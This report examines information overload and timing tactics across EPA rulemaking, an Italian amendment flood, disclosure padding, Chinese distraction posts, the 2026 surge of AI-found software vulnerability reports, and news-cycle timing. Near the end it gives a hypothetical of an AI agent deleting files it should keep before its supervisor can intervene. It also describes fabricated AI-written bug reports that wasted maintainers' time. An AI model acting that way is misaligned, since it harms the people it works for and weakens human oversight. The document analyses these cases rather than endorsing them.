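Two accounts in the study show how hard it is to tell help from pressure. A company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation full of technical data. The company gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work, and the official said the draft had "a tremendous impact". An EPA official said the agency welcomed early contact with industry because, without it, staff would look things up in textbooks and write ridiculous rules about processes they did not understand.

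Some of the disadvantage that public interest groups faced came from concealment and a lack of expertise rather than from overload. The EPA had no duty to record its early meetings, so groups might never hear of them. Some groups also lacked the engineering knowledge to follow the material, and more reading time alone would not have supplied it.

The Tobin Project's volume on regulatory capture is more optimistic. It concludes that past claims of capture were often greatly exaggerated, and it lists judicial review and public comment among the defences against capture. Both helped less than might be expected with the air pollution rules. Public interest groups missed more than half of the comment periods, and the courts reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules, as Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*. The possibility of a lawsuit may still have made the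 EPA more careful with the rest.

### Calderoli's 82 million amendments

In September 2015 the Italian Senate was debating a constitutional reform that would change the Senate. Roberto Calderoli, a senator for the opposition Northern League and a vice-president of the chamber, filed 82,730,460 amendments by his own count, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Riforme, maggioranza presenta 3 emendamenti*. He handed in 200 of them on paper and the rest on DVD.

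An algorithm had generated them. The Senate would have needed about 157 years, working day and night, to spend one minute on each.

Calderoli did not have to mislead anyone. An amendment is a proposal, so it is neither true nor false, and he told journalists exactly how many he had filed. The Senate normally has to deal with the amendments to a bill before it can pass the bill, so he was counting on a large enough number to hold up the reform indefinitely.

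The Senate disposed of the amendments in stages, mostly without reading them. Blitz Quotidiano's *Grasso al Pd* reports that the League withdrew about 11 million amendments to the first two articles. Pietro Grasso, the Senate's president, then ruled about 75 million others inadmissible. Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato, Grasso taglia i 75 milioni di emendamenti Lega* reports him saying that his office could not examine the merits of such an abnormal number within the timetable, and that allowing time for it would have set a precedent for blocking Parliament's work.

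The published figures don't add up exactly. Subtracting 11 million from Calderoli's count leaves fewer than 75 million, although Blitz Quotidiano also gives a rounded total of 85 million for the whole bill. FIRSTonline's *Ddl Boschi, Grasso ammette 19 votazioni segrete su articolo 1* also gives 75 million as the number Grasso rejected.

About 383,500 amendments remained. At a minute each, they would have taken 266 days and nights, and the final vote was two weeks away. Grasso made further cuts, and the government's side also used a "kangaroo", the Italian name for a device that lets the chamber jump over amendments. Roberto Cociancich, a senator from the governing Democratic Party, proposed an amendment that rewrote all of article 1. If it passed, the other amendments to that article would fall automatically. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato, scontro sul canguro che cancella 19 voti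 segreti*, these included 19 that were due for a secret ballot and were dangerous for the government. Calderoli called the move an "attack on democracy".

His complaint had some merit, even though he had created much of the problem. Grasso could not examine the 75 million amendments individually, so he threw out any serious ones with the rest. The kangaroo procedure also put at risk 19 votes that had survived Grasso's cuts. A flood of amendments gives the majority a reason to use shortcuts, which can also remove proposals that deserve a debate.

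The flood of amendments did not stop the reform. The Senate passed the bill on 13 October, five days later than the prime minister, Matteo Renzi, had wanted. Grasso could reject the amendments in bulk because he had the authority to decide what the Senate would consider, whereas the EPA has no such power over the comments it receives.

### When a seller gains from adding true facts

Sellers often have to tell customers things they would rather not mention. Persson models how they might respond. In the model, firms choose what information to supply to a consumer who can take in only some of it before deciding what to buy. The firms know about this limit and compete for her attention or try to steer it.

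A much simpler example than Persson's, with invented numbers, shows when a firm gains by burying a fact that it has to disclose. A lender must disclose a large exit fee on its loans. The customer has time to read 10 statements, which she picks at random because she can't tell in advance which ones matter. If she finds the fee, she walks away. If she doesn't, she takes the loan and the lender earns $200. The document starts with 8 statements, and each extra one costs the lender $1 per customer. For a document of n statements, where n is at least 10, the lender's average profit is

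200 × (1 − 10/n) − (n − 8)

| Statements in the document | Chance that she finds the fee | Lender's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | $0 |
| 10 | 100% | −$2 |
| 20 | 50% | $88 |
| 45 | 22% | $119 |
| 100 | 10% | $88 |

The first two additions don't help the lender, because she can still read the whole document. Once it is too long for her to finish, each addition helps less than the one before, and beyond about 45 statements each one costs the lender more than it brings in.

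The lender gains from hiding the fee only if knowing about it would change the customer's decision and she cannot easily find it. A bold heading that said "Exit fee" would let her find it despite the padding.

The customer must also be willing to sign without having read everything. Honest lenders often write long documents too, so she can't tell from the length whether a lender is hiding something. If she refused every long document to avoid the fee, she would turn down honest lenders as well.

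Firms with nothing to hide can also overload customers by competing with each other. Suppose that two firms each publish five facts that a shopper ought to know. She has time to read ten statements, so she learns all of them. One firm then adds five flattering but trivial statements. It now has 10 of the 15 statements and gets two-thirds of her reading time. Its rival does the same. Each firm again gets half of her reading time, but she now reads only ten of 20 statements and learns, on average, five of the ten facts that matter. If only one firm cut its trivial statements, it would lose attention to the other.

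An earlier version of Persson's paper, from 2013, applies the argument to any decision-maker who receives information from parties with an interest in the outcome. That would include a regulator reading comments. The model's most practical result is that a disclosure law that would help people with unlimited attention may do nothing for people with limited attention.

Privacy policies are a familiar example of many firms together producing too much to read. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. They took the typical policy on a popular website to be about 2,500 words long, or ten minutes' reading. Reading every policy once would take about 244 hours, or six full-time working weeks. Someone who spent 20 minutes a week on it would cover about 7% of the material in a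 year.

Reading the policies would take those 244 hours, but hardly anyone tries. The estimate doesn't measure the harm from not reading them, since many policies contain nothing that would change a visitor's mind. It is also old, and people now use apps and a few large platforms for much of what they once did on separate websites. But it shows that ten minutes of reading, a reasonable demand from any one site, is impossible to manage when every site asks for it.

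### Posts that change the subject

Governments can also add material to public debate to distract attention from something else. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in south-eastern China. The emails contained tens of thousands of social media posts. Most of the writers were government employees posing as ordinary citizens.

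King and colleagues found that most of the posts praised the country, its history or the Communist Party. Almost none were arguments with the government's critics, although many observers had assumed that such writers engaged in them. The posts came in bursts, often at times when protests seemed possible. Extrapolating from Zhanggong, King and colleagues estimated that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year across China.

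Chinese users were writing roughly 80 billion posts a year on commercial platforms alone. Even if all 448 million posts had appeared there, they would have made up about 0.6% of the total, and around half went to government websites instead. They could crowd out other subjects only if they appeared together, in one place, on an important day.

The posts also involved deception, since readers thought they were hearing from fellow citizens. That deception affected any reader who would have ignored the posts on learning who wrote them. Another reader might have known who wrote them and still lost track of a protest among pages of cheerful comments about national heroes, which would be overload. King and colleagues inferred the purpose of the posts from their content and timing and did not measure how readers reacted, so we can't tell from their study how common each kind of reader was. A government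 could try the same method under its own name, which would remove the deception and leave only the overload.

### Telling obstruction from thoroughness

Nearly everyone who sends too much material can say they were being thorough, and often they are right. A litigant who leaves out a document may be accused of hiding it. Wagner quotes lawyers who advise companies to give an agency all relevant information supporting their concerns, which is sensible when companies can lose their right to sue by leaving something out. She also accepts that information capture can occur when nobody is trying to manipulate anything. Even useful material, such as valid bug reports, can overwhelm the people who asked for it.

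The number of pages is therefore poor evidence of intent. How the sender handled the files' existing order is better evidence. A company that sends its files as it keeps them saves itself work, but replacing clear file names with meaningless ones takes extra work, and it is hard to see who benefits except a sender who wants the reader to get lost. Refusing to share an existing index also suggests this intent, because sharing it would take almost no effort.

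Senders sometimes reveal that they knew which items mattered. During the fight over the Italian reform, SEL, a smaller opposition party, withdrew all but about 1,100 of its 62,000 amendments, keeping those that dealt with the substance of the bill.

Repetition is another clue, though an ambiguous one. Calderoli's software could produce endless variations that gave the Senate more to read but no new ideas. But an agency that receives ten thousand identical letters from ten thousand citizens learns how many people cared enough to write.

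Even clear evidence of strategy may not show anything improper. Wagner cites Patrick Schmidt's case study of a workplace safety rule, in which the successful parties put many possible grounds for a lawsuit in the record and then used them as leverage over the agency. Their strategy was clear, but each objection may still have been valid, and the law required them to raise it then or lose the right to raise it later. Page limits and quotas apply to every sender alike, so no one has to judge motive.

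In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received roughly 50,000 more applications than in November, and the applicants' motives are unclear. Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. That would explain how applicants could file so many, but not why they wanted to. Inventors may have filed ideas that were previously not worth a lawyer's fee, or a few companies may have rushed to file before their rivals. The figures contain no evidence that anyone intended to overwhelm the examiners.

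A breakdown by applicant would help explain the increase. If the extra applications came from thousands of firms, the most likely explanation would be cheaper drafting. If a handful of firms filed most of them, that would suggest a deliberate strategy, although probably one aimed at competitors.

In Japan, examiners take up an application only if someone requests examination and pays a fee within three years of filing. Applicants who pay presumably want a patent. If most applicants never pay, the surge will add far less to examiners' work than the headline figure implies, though examiners may still have to search the published applications when they judge later inventions.

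The load also depends on what the applications contain. Naito contrasts an application that has three claims and a ten-page description with one that has fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Each counts as one filing in the monthly total.

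## A measured case: valid software vulnerability reports in 2026

The Japanese patent figures show a surge in applications but little about what they contained. In 2026, software projects had a similar surge in vulnerability reports, which the people who had to read them have described in detail. Most senders seem to have meant well, and most of the problems they reported were real.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent, such as reading private files or taking over the computer. People who find one usually report it privately to the project's maintainers, the programmers who look after the code, so that they can release a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. Each confirmed vulnerability normally gets a public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that users know they need to update.

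The projects under most strain are open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code. Volunteers maintain the vast majority of them, and the median project has one maintainer, according to a talk that Brockmeier (2026) describes in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

### Why one report takes hours

The speaker was Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, and still leads it. Curl runs in perhaps 30 billion installations, from phones to cars. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), he handles a report by checking whether the claim is true, judging how serious it is, writing a patch, working out when the mistake entered the code and writing a public advisory, while corresponding with the reporter and his team. He says in his slides for a talk in October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that this takes hours to days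 per report. The fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem, so most of the time goes on assessing the report.

In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation suggested that each report takes two to eight hours of work. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, which would take 4 to 24 hours. At one report a day, the weekly load would be 14 to 56 hours.

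AI has made reports much cheaper to produce. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security company, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them, at half an hour each, came to $128,000 of an engineer's time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. That figure doesn't include fixing anything.

If nobody reviews a report, the default outcome is that the flaw stays in the software, where an attacker may find it too.

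### From false reports to true ones

In 2025 curl's main problem was fabricated vulnerability reports. One described an attack on its HTTP/3 code and included output from a debugging session, but the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the session was made up. Stenberg told his audience that about one in six reports used to describe a real security flaw, but that the share had since fallen to one in 20 or 30. The fabricated reports wasted time by deception, because Stenberg would have been spared the work if someone had told him that the function wasn't in curl.

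He blamed the money curl paid for reports, which ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Curl stopped paying in January 2026, and by spring the invented reports had almost disappeared. The end of the payments may not be the only cause, because AI models were also improving quickly.

Good reports then arrived in large numbers. By late May curl was getting more than one a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. TechSpot reports a steeper rise at the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's maintainers say they went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, at least an elevenfold increase. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that messages to its security inbox had risen from about nine a month to about 70, including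 enquiries as well as reports. All these figures come from the projects themselves.

Stenberg also notes in his slides that better reports take longer to handle. Maintainers can reject a fabricated report as soon as they find that the function it describes doesn't exist, but a good report may include a working demonstration and hundreds of lines of explanation, all of which they have to work through. The number of reports and the time needed for each therefore both rose.

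Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week, and the reports pushed him beyond that. His wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Work on new features largely stopped. He felt he had to keep up with the reports because otherwise the backlog would grow, as the queue formula predicts.

### The backlog from Claude Mythos Preview

The fullest public count of reports and fixes comes from a single sender, the AI company Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 it used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source code for vulnerabilities, and it hired outside security firms to check the findings before passing them on. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives the counts for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) gives later counts, which also include findings from its other models.

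| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The security vendor Tuskira calculated from the May figures that the programme produced about 25 verified vulnerabilities a day over nine weeks, while maintainers made about 1.5 credited repairs a day. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* reports the ratio as roughly 16.5 to one.

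That ratio is 1,596 divided by 97, so even a flaw reported the day before counts as unrepaired. Anthropic, quoted in SecurityWeek, gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. The programme was still early in the 90-day window set by Anthropic's disclosure policy. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so the count of repairs was probably too low. The programme was also adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

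By November the 90 days had passed for everything reported in May. Even if all 629 known fixes had gone to those first 1,596 reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known fix. So the newness of the reports can't explain the whole gap. Unannounced fixes and duplicates may each explain some of it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November totals were lower than October's because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

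Repairs sped up. From May to November, the number of known fixes rose by about three a day, twice Tuskira's rate. But the number of reports rose by about 21 a day, so those without a known fix grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The Decoder reports that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, and that a serious flaw takes an average of two weeks to fix.

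Anthropic says human checking is also the step that limits how much it can report, and by November the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible vulnerabilities. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without their independent review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The 94.2% rate covers only what the firms reviewed, and Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

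### What "accurate" covers

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive when an outside firm confirms that the bug is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

Curl's experience in November shows how much this definition matters. The project had signed up for a free Anthropic scanning service, which sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team agreed that five were vulnerabilities. Another 36 were bugs with no real effect on security, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the flaw it warned about.

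The scanner found a real fault in 41 of 45 cases (91%) and a real vulnerability in 11%. Curl may be an extreme case, because its developers and outside auditors had already checked the code extensively and the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Earlier in the year, about 43% of the reports curl received described ordinary bugs.

Forty of the 45 findings were wrongly called vulnerabilities, but telling the team that most of the labels were wrong would have saved it no work. The team already expected most of the findings to be minor and still had to study all 45 to identify the five actual vulnerabilities.

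One earlier report shows how a true but trivial finding can keep taking up time. Curl could accept the wrong security certificate if the user typed a web address beginning with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attack would have needed a long series of unlikely conditions. Stenberg and his colleagues fixed the bug in December 2025 and declined to give it a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, an organisation that handles CVE disputes, and MITRE asked curl to explain the decision in February, May and June.

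Duplicate reports are also true, but they give the recipient no new information. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* item, several researchers often report such a bug on the same day. Torvalds complained that people on the list spent all their time forwarding messages or explaining that someone had fixed the bug weeks earlier.

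### What the maintainers changed

Some projects gave up part of the secrecy. In an announcement that LinuxBot reposted in *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, Torvalds argued that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", so handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. Private lists probably also lead to more duplicate reports, because a finder can't see that someone else has already reported the bug.

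Curl grades vulnerabilities low, medium, high or critical, and since 26 October it has asked people to report low and medium ones publicly. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but outsiders can now help. The drawback is that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw before the fix ships. The team considered ignoring low-severity flaws altogether, but the CVE system allows appeals, so someone else could issue a CVE number anyway.

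Maintainers also began to ask more of people who submit reports. GitHub now requires every report about its own products to include a working demonstration of the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Torvalds wants reporters to send a patch. Stenberg would like both, plus an opening paragraph written by a human.

These demands move work from the reader to the sender, but AI has made part of that work easy. Stenberg says a demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a report and now takes a prompt or two, so asking for one will screen out fewer people than it once did. Patches help less than they might, because although a few from the scanning service were almost right, in most cases a person had to work through the long report and write the fix.

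Stricter intake does not remove the delays for good researchers. Shubham Shah, an experienced researcher, complains that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He says he can't see himself continuing to send his best work to programmes that treat him the same as a stranger with no record.

Another approach is to check the findings before maintainers see them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, or about 16 per project. This spares maintainers most of the sorting, but someone else has to pay for the checking, and the projects still have to deal with the reports that pass.

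More people would help most directly. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five industry initiatives that started within about two months in 2026. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to one of them, Lightwell, though it focuses on the software versions its business customers use. The Linux Foundation's Akrites plans a shared security response team for open-source projects. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to fund more developers but doubts that many will. The kernel's maintainers also gave themselves less to review by deleting a batch of old drivers and an obsolete networking subsystem that had accounted for dozens of CVEs.

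Curl's most drastic measure was to accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from paying customers. The maintainers rested and caught up on neglected features. They feared that a month's worth of reports would arrive when they reopened, but Stenberg (2026) counted seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity. That was about the normal rate, so most people who would have reported something in July apparently did not hold on to it until August. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had found anything in the meantime, but that it was too early to tell.

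### Do these reports still deserve priority?

Curl's pause broke a strong convention that maintainers should answer vulnerability reports promptly, even though they may ignore ordinary bug reports. Filippo Valsorda taught this convention to new team members when he led security for the Go programming language. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that the reasons for it no longer apply.

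Valsorda argues that maintainers used to owe researchers a prompt answer because researchers found flaws that took rare skill to find, and kept quiet about them while the maintainers prepared a fix. Now that AI models can find most of the same flaws, maintainers can run the search themselves, and so can attackers, who don't need to wait for a researcher to publish. What maintainers lack is time to work out which findings are real. A stranger's report doesn't help with that, because it is about as likely to be right as the output of the maintainers' own AI tool. Valsorda concludes that maintainers should spend their time sorting findings, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones, wherever the findings come from.

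He admits that not everyone can run the best models yet, but expects freely available ones to catch up within one to three months. Curl's experience supports the caveat. Anthropic's programme offered Stenberg access to Mythos, but after weeks of delay he had to settle for a scan that someone else ran for him.

In September, curl also received a report that is hard to fit into the argument. An Anthropic researcher had found a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Many conditions had to be met for the attack to work, and a crash was more likely, but it was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. The team confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and kept the details secret until the fix came out on 14 October. The flaw had remained in curl even after several AI tools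 had scanned the code and prompted more than 200 bug fixes.

Valsorda could reply that an AI company's scanner apparently found the flaw, so an attacker's might have too. That is a reason to fix such flaws quickly, but it doesn't show that secrecy is useless. If attackers also struggle to tell real flaws from false alarms, as he thinks they probably do, a public report that maintainers have confirmed lets them skip that work.

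Stenberg also rejects ignoring reports just because they come from AI, since a real flaw exposes users however someone found it. His customers with support contracts also pay partly for secure releases. But his new policy moves partly towards Valsorda's position, because it treats minor vulnerabilities much like ordinary bugs and keeps the old procedure for serious ones. This depends on telling the two apart with little effort. Curl's team could quickly place over 90% of recent submissions below the high grade, but someone still has to look at every report.

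## Acting when attention is elsewhere

When a holiday or other matters already take up people's attention, an attacker only has to choose when to act. One who had found a flaw in curl, for example, might have done well to save it for the project's July pause, and wouldn't have needed to send the maintainers anything.

An invented example shows how much the date can matter. A compliance officer has eight hours a day to check files. She has five hours of other work on Monday and 15 on Thursday, when the quarter closes. If a file that takes an hour arrives on Monday, she has time to read it. If it arrives on Thursday, she has 16 hours of work and can cover only half, so the file has a 50% chance of going unread if she picks at random. To get the same odds on Monday, the sender would have to add ten hours of material. He gains only if unread files go ahead, because if they wait, she can read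 his on a quieter day.

Acting while attention is elsewhere does not require lying. Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, recalls a leaked memo that Jo Moore, a spin doctor for Britain's Labour Party, sent to her superiors on the afternoon of 11 September 2001. She wrote that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Anything they released that day could have been true and publicly available.

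Some timing does hide things. Moshe Ya'alon, soon to be Israel's military chief of staff, said in 2002 that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them hard to photograph. On a busy news day, by contrast, reporters can still get pictures but may have no airtime for them.

### Israeli operations and American news

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, tested whether Israel and Palestinian groups timed their attacks to avoid American news coverage. They used daily records of deadly attacks by both sides from September 2000 to November 2011, and data on the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC.

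Those programmes last 30 minutes, and editors put the most important stories first and give them more time. The length of the first three stories unrelated to Israel or Palestine is therefore a rough measure of how much other major news there is. The median was 8.3 minutes. In the discussion paper that preceded the article, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) found that after an attack, four more minutes of other major news was associated with 25% less coverage of the conflict.

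A correlation between busy news days and attacks would be weak evidence of motive, because an event such as the war in Iraq could have both filled American news and changed Israel's military plans. Durante and Zhuravskaya therefore looked at events scheduled in advance: American general elections, major presidential primaries and caucuses, inaugurations and the football World Cup. They excluded party conventions and State of the Union addresses because speakers there often discussed foreign policy. The final list covered 159 days.

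Israel carried out deadly attacks on 53.2% of the days around these events and on 38.7% of other days. After controls for season, year and recent Palestinian attacks, the gap was 11 percentage points, and the death toll was about one and a half times as high.

The calendar matters because planners can look up the date of an election but not the date of an earthquake. Durante and Zhuravskaya repeated the test with 106 of the deadlier disasters in the United States. These also filled the news, but Israeli attacks did not become more frequent. If something other than planning linked attacks to busy news, attacks should probably have increased during the disasters too.

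The kinds of attack also fit the idea that planners chose the date. Attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and so produce damaging reports, had a clear relationship with the news. There was no clear relationship for attacks with light weapons or for targeted killings of militant leaders, which the army carries out whenever it gets a chance. Comparisons between fatal and non-fatal attacks, and between densely and sparsely populated areas, pointed the same way, but the differences could have been chance.

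Israel seems to have cared most about the news on the day after an attack. Same-day and next-day stories were equally likely to report the number of victims, but next-day stories were much more likely to include interviews with relatives and pictures of funerals. An American viewer could still have learned of the attack on the day it happened, but would have seen less of the suffering it caused because an election filled the next evening's news.

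Palestinian attacks showed no such pattern. This is hard to interpret, because the groups acted independently and some may have wanted publicity.

The choice of events also raises some doubt. Three month-long World Cups fell within the period and probably account for more than half of the 159 days. People in Israel and the Palestinian territories watch football too, so the fighting could have changed for local reasons. The steady rate of Palestinian attacks counts against this, but the evidence of intent is still a pattern of dates. Ya'alon's remarks show that officers thought about the media, but he was talking about tanks and helicopters and didn't mention election calendars.

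### Do investors miss news on Fridays?

Researchers can use share prices to measure how an audience reacts. When a company announces its quarterly earnings, investors who read the news trade on it and the price moves. If many of them miss it, the price should move less at first and more later, as they catch up.

DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, looked for this pattern on Fridays, when the coming weekend might distract people. They used 143,583 announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, 8,166 of them on Fridays. They ranked these by how far earnings beat or missed analysts' forecasts, then compared share returns after the best news with those after the worst.

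By the end of the next trading day, the gap between the two was 5.8 percentage points for announcements made Monday to Thursday and 0.9 points smaller for Friday announcements. Over roughly the next three and a half months, the gap grew by 4.5 points for Monday to Thursday announcements and by about 8 points for Friday ones. DellaVigna and Pollet describe this as a 15% weaker immediate reaction and a 70% stronger delayed reaction to Friday news. About 60% of the total reaction to Friday news was delayed, compared with 40% on other days.

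Prices caught up slowly, with most of the extra movement appearing about 30 trading days after the announcement. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors did not realise they had ignored something until they had another reason to look at the company. They also considered whether weekend news left investors too busy on Monday to deal with Friday's. But trading volume was 10% lower on Mondays, which suggests that investors were not unusually busy. In their account, the weekend reduces investors' capacity to process news without adding to their workload.

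They also explain why a manager would care which day news is released. In their model, the share price eventually reaches the same level however many investors are distracted at first, so a manager who cares only about the long run has no reason to prefer Friday. A manager who wants a high price this week benefits from releasing bad news when fewer people are paying attention. An earlier version of the work, *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, found that Friday announcements were 45% more likely to fall short of forecasts.

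The weak point is that companies choose which day to announce news, so those that choose Fridays may differ from the rest. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, also found weaker reactions on Fridays to five kinds of news: earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks and new share issues. They then separated companies that had announced on a Friday at least once from those that never had.

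In a summary of the work, Vedrashko (2016) reports that companies that sometimes used Fridays also got weaker reactions from Monday to Thursday. Among those companies alone, reactions on Fridays were no different from those on other days.

For example, suppose prices move by 4% on news from one group of companies and by 6% on news from all the others, whatever the day. If only the first group announces news on Fridays, the average move is 4% on Fridays and between 4% and 6% on other days. Investors would then seem less attentive on Fridays, even though their attention is the same all week.

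DellaVigna and Pollet had admitted that they could not fully control for differences between companies. They also tested only the companies that made between 10% and 90% of their announcements on Fridays. Among these companies, the immediate Friday effect was smaller, as Michaely and colleagues would expect. But the delayed effect was larger, which is harder to reconcile with their explanation.

Michaely and colleagues concluded that the American effect disappears after the correction, even for earnings announcements. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, write that it remains for earnings announcements. They found no sign that investors in Australia neglect Friday announcements, and they credit the country's system of continuous disclosure.

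The evidence that managers time their announcements has held up better. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, also from 2016, Michaely and colleagues examined both the weekday and the time of day, and found that companies announce their worst earnings news on Friday evenings. Insiders then trade in the direction of the news, and the later price movement is larger than for any other time slot. This suggests that the market reacts slowly to Friday evening news, even if it doesn't react slowly on Fridays in general.

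The time of day may matter more than the day of the week when companies announce earnings. According to a summary of *Market (In) Attention and The Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2014), investors pay less attention after the market closes but as much on Fridays as on other weekdays. Managers still report more bad news on Fridays. If that is right, some of them are deliberately choosing Fridays to hide bad news even though it doesn't work, so a manager's choice of day is poor evidence that investors were distracted.

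### Days when many companies report

A day when many companies report earnings is more like the compliance officer's Thursday, because researchers can count the items competing for attention. In *Driven to Distraction*, Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009) counted how many other companies announced earnings on the same day. On days with more announcements, a company's share price and trading volume initially reacted much less to its own earnings surprise, and the price moved much more afterwards.

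These clusters of announcements form without anyone planning them. In DellaVigna and Pollet's data, more than 80% of announcements came on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, and most fell in January, April, July or October. A company with excellent results can be overlooked as easily as one with bad news to hide, so a muted reaction on a busy day is not evidence that the company chose that day to avoid attention.

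Companies can also pick busy days on purpose, and as with Fridays, those that do may be ones whose news moves prices less anyway. More direct measures of attention give some support to the distraction explanation. IR Magazine's *Friday* (2014) reports research in which announcements on busy days led to fewer news stories and fewer downloads from EDGAR, the American regulator's database of company filings. However, dull companies would also attract fewer readers.

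### Would an attentive audience have prevented the harm?

The studies of attacks and share prices suggest that some actors time their actions for when attention is elsewhere, and that some audiences react less when distracted. A case counts as overload only if an attentive audience would have averted the harm, and these studies don't establish that.

Planners of the Israeli attacks who expected heavy coverage may have cancelled an attack or only moved it. Durante and Zhuravskaya calculated both extremes. If planners only moved attacks, there would be about 12 a month, killing 25 Palestinians, however busy the American news was. If they cancelled them, a month with very little other news would have seven attacks and 20 deaths, and a month packed with predictable events would have 18 attacks and 85 deaths. The truth is probably in between, but there were too few data to say where.

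Even then, more coverage would have led Israel to cancel an attack only if viewers had seen it and objected, American politicians had responded, and Israel had given way or at least expected to. Such pressure is possible. In April 2002 President George W. Bush dropped his unqualified support for Israel's military action and declared that "enough is enough". But the study measured broadcasts and attacks, so we can't infer from it how often more coverage would have produced that kind of pressure.

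An investor has more control, because she can protect herself by reading Friday's bad results before buying shares on Monday. DellaVigna and Pollet calculated that a strategy based on the larger delayed reaction to Friday news would have earned almost 4% a month at the expense of whoever traded at the wrong price, though they thought this figure implausibly large. We also can't tell from prices who missed the announcement, or whether reading it would have changed their decision. Someone who puts the same sum into an index fund every month, for example, would have bought anyway.

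Drug safety alerts are closer to a case where attention would prevent physical harm, because a doctor who sees one can change a prescription. *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study that compared alerts by day of the week. People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media, and 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. The researchers propose that Friday alerts are therefore less effective at reducing side effects.

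Health regulators issue these alerts, so the timing may not be strategic. Friday alerts may also concern less serious side effects or less common drugs, which would attract less notice on any day. For alerts that can safely wait a day or two, a regulator could test whether the day itself matters by choosing it at random and counting the side effects that follow.

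## Acting faster than a person can respond

A compliance officer may be attentive and have plenty of time to check a single payment. But if reading the file takes an hour and the payment leaves the bank a second after the order arrives, she can't stop it in time.

Response lag is the time from the start of a harmful action to the moment a person's intervention takes effect. It has five parts: noticing the action, understanding it, deciding what to do, intervening, and waiting for the intervention to take effect. Suppose an AI agent starts deleting files it should keep. Its supervisor looks at the log after six minutes. She needs five more to work out what the deletions are, two to decide to stop the agent and one to find the right control, and the agent takes another minute to finish what it has already started. The lag is 15 minutes. An alarm at the first deletion could save nearly six minutes,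 while a control that was easier to find would save less than one.

### How quickly people react

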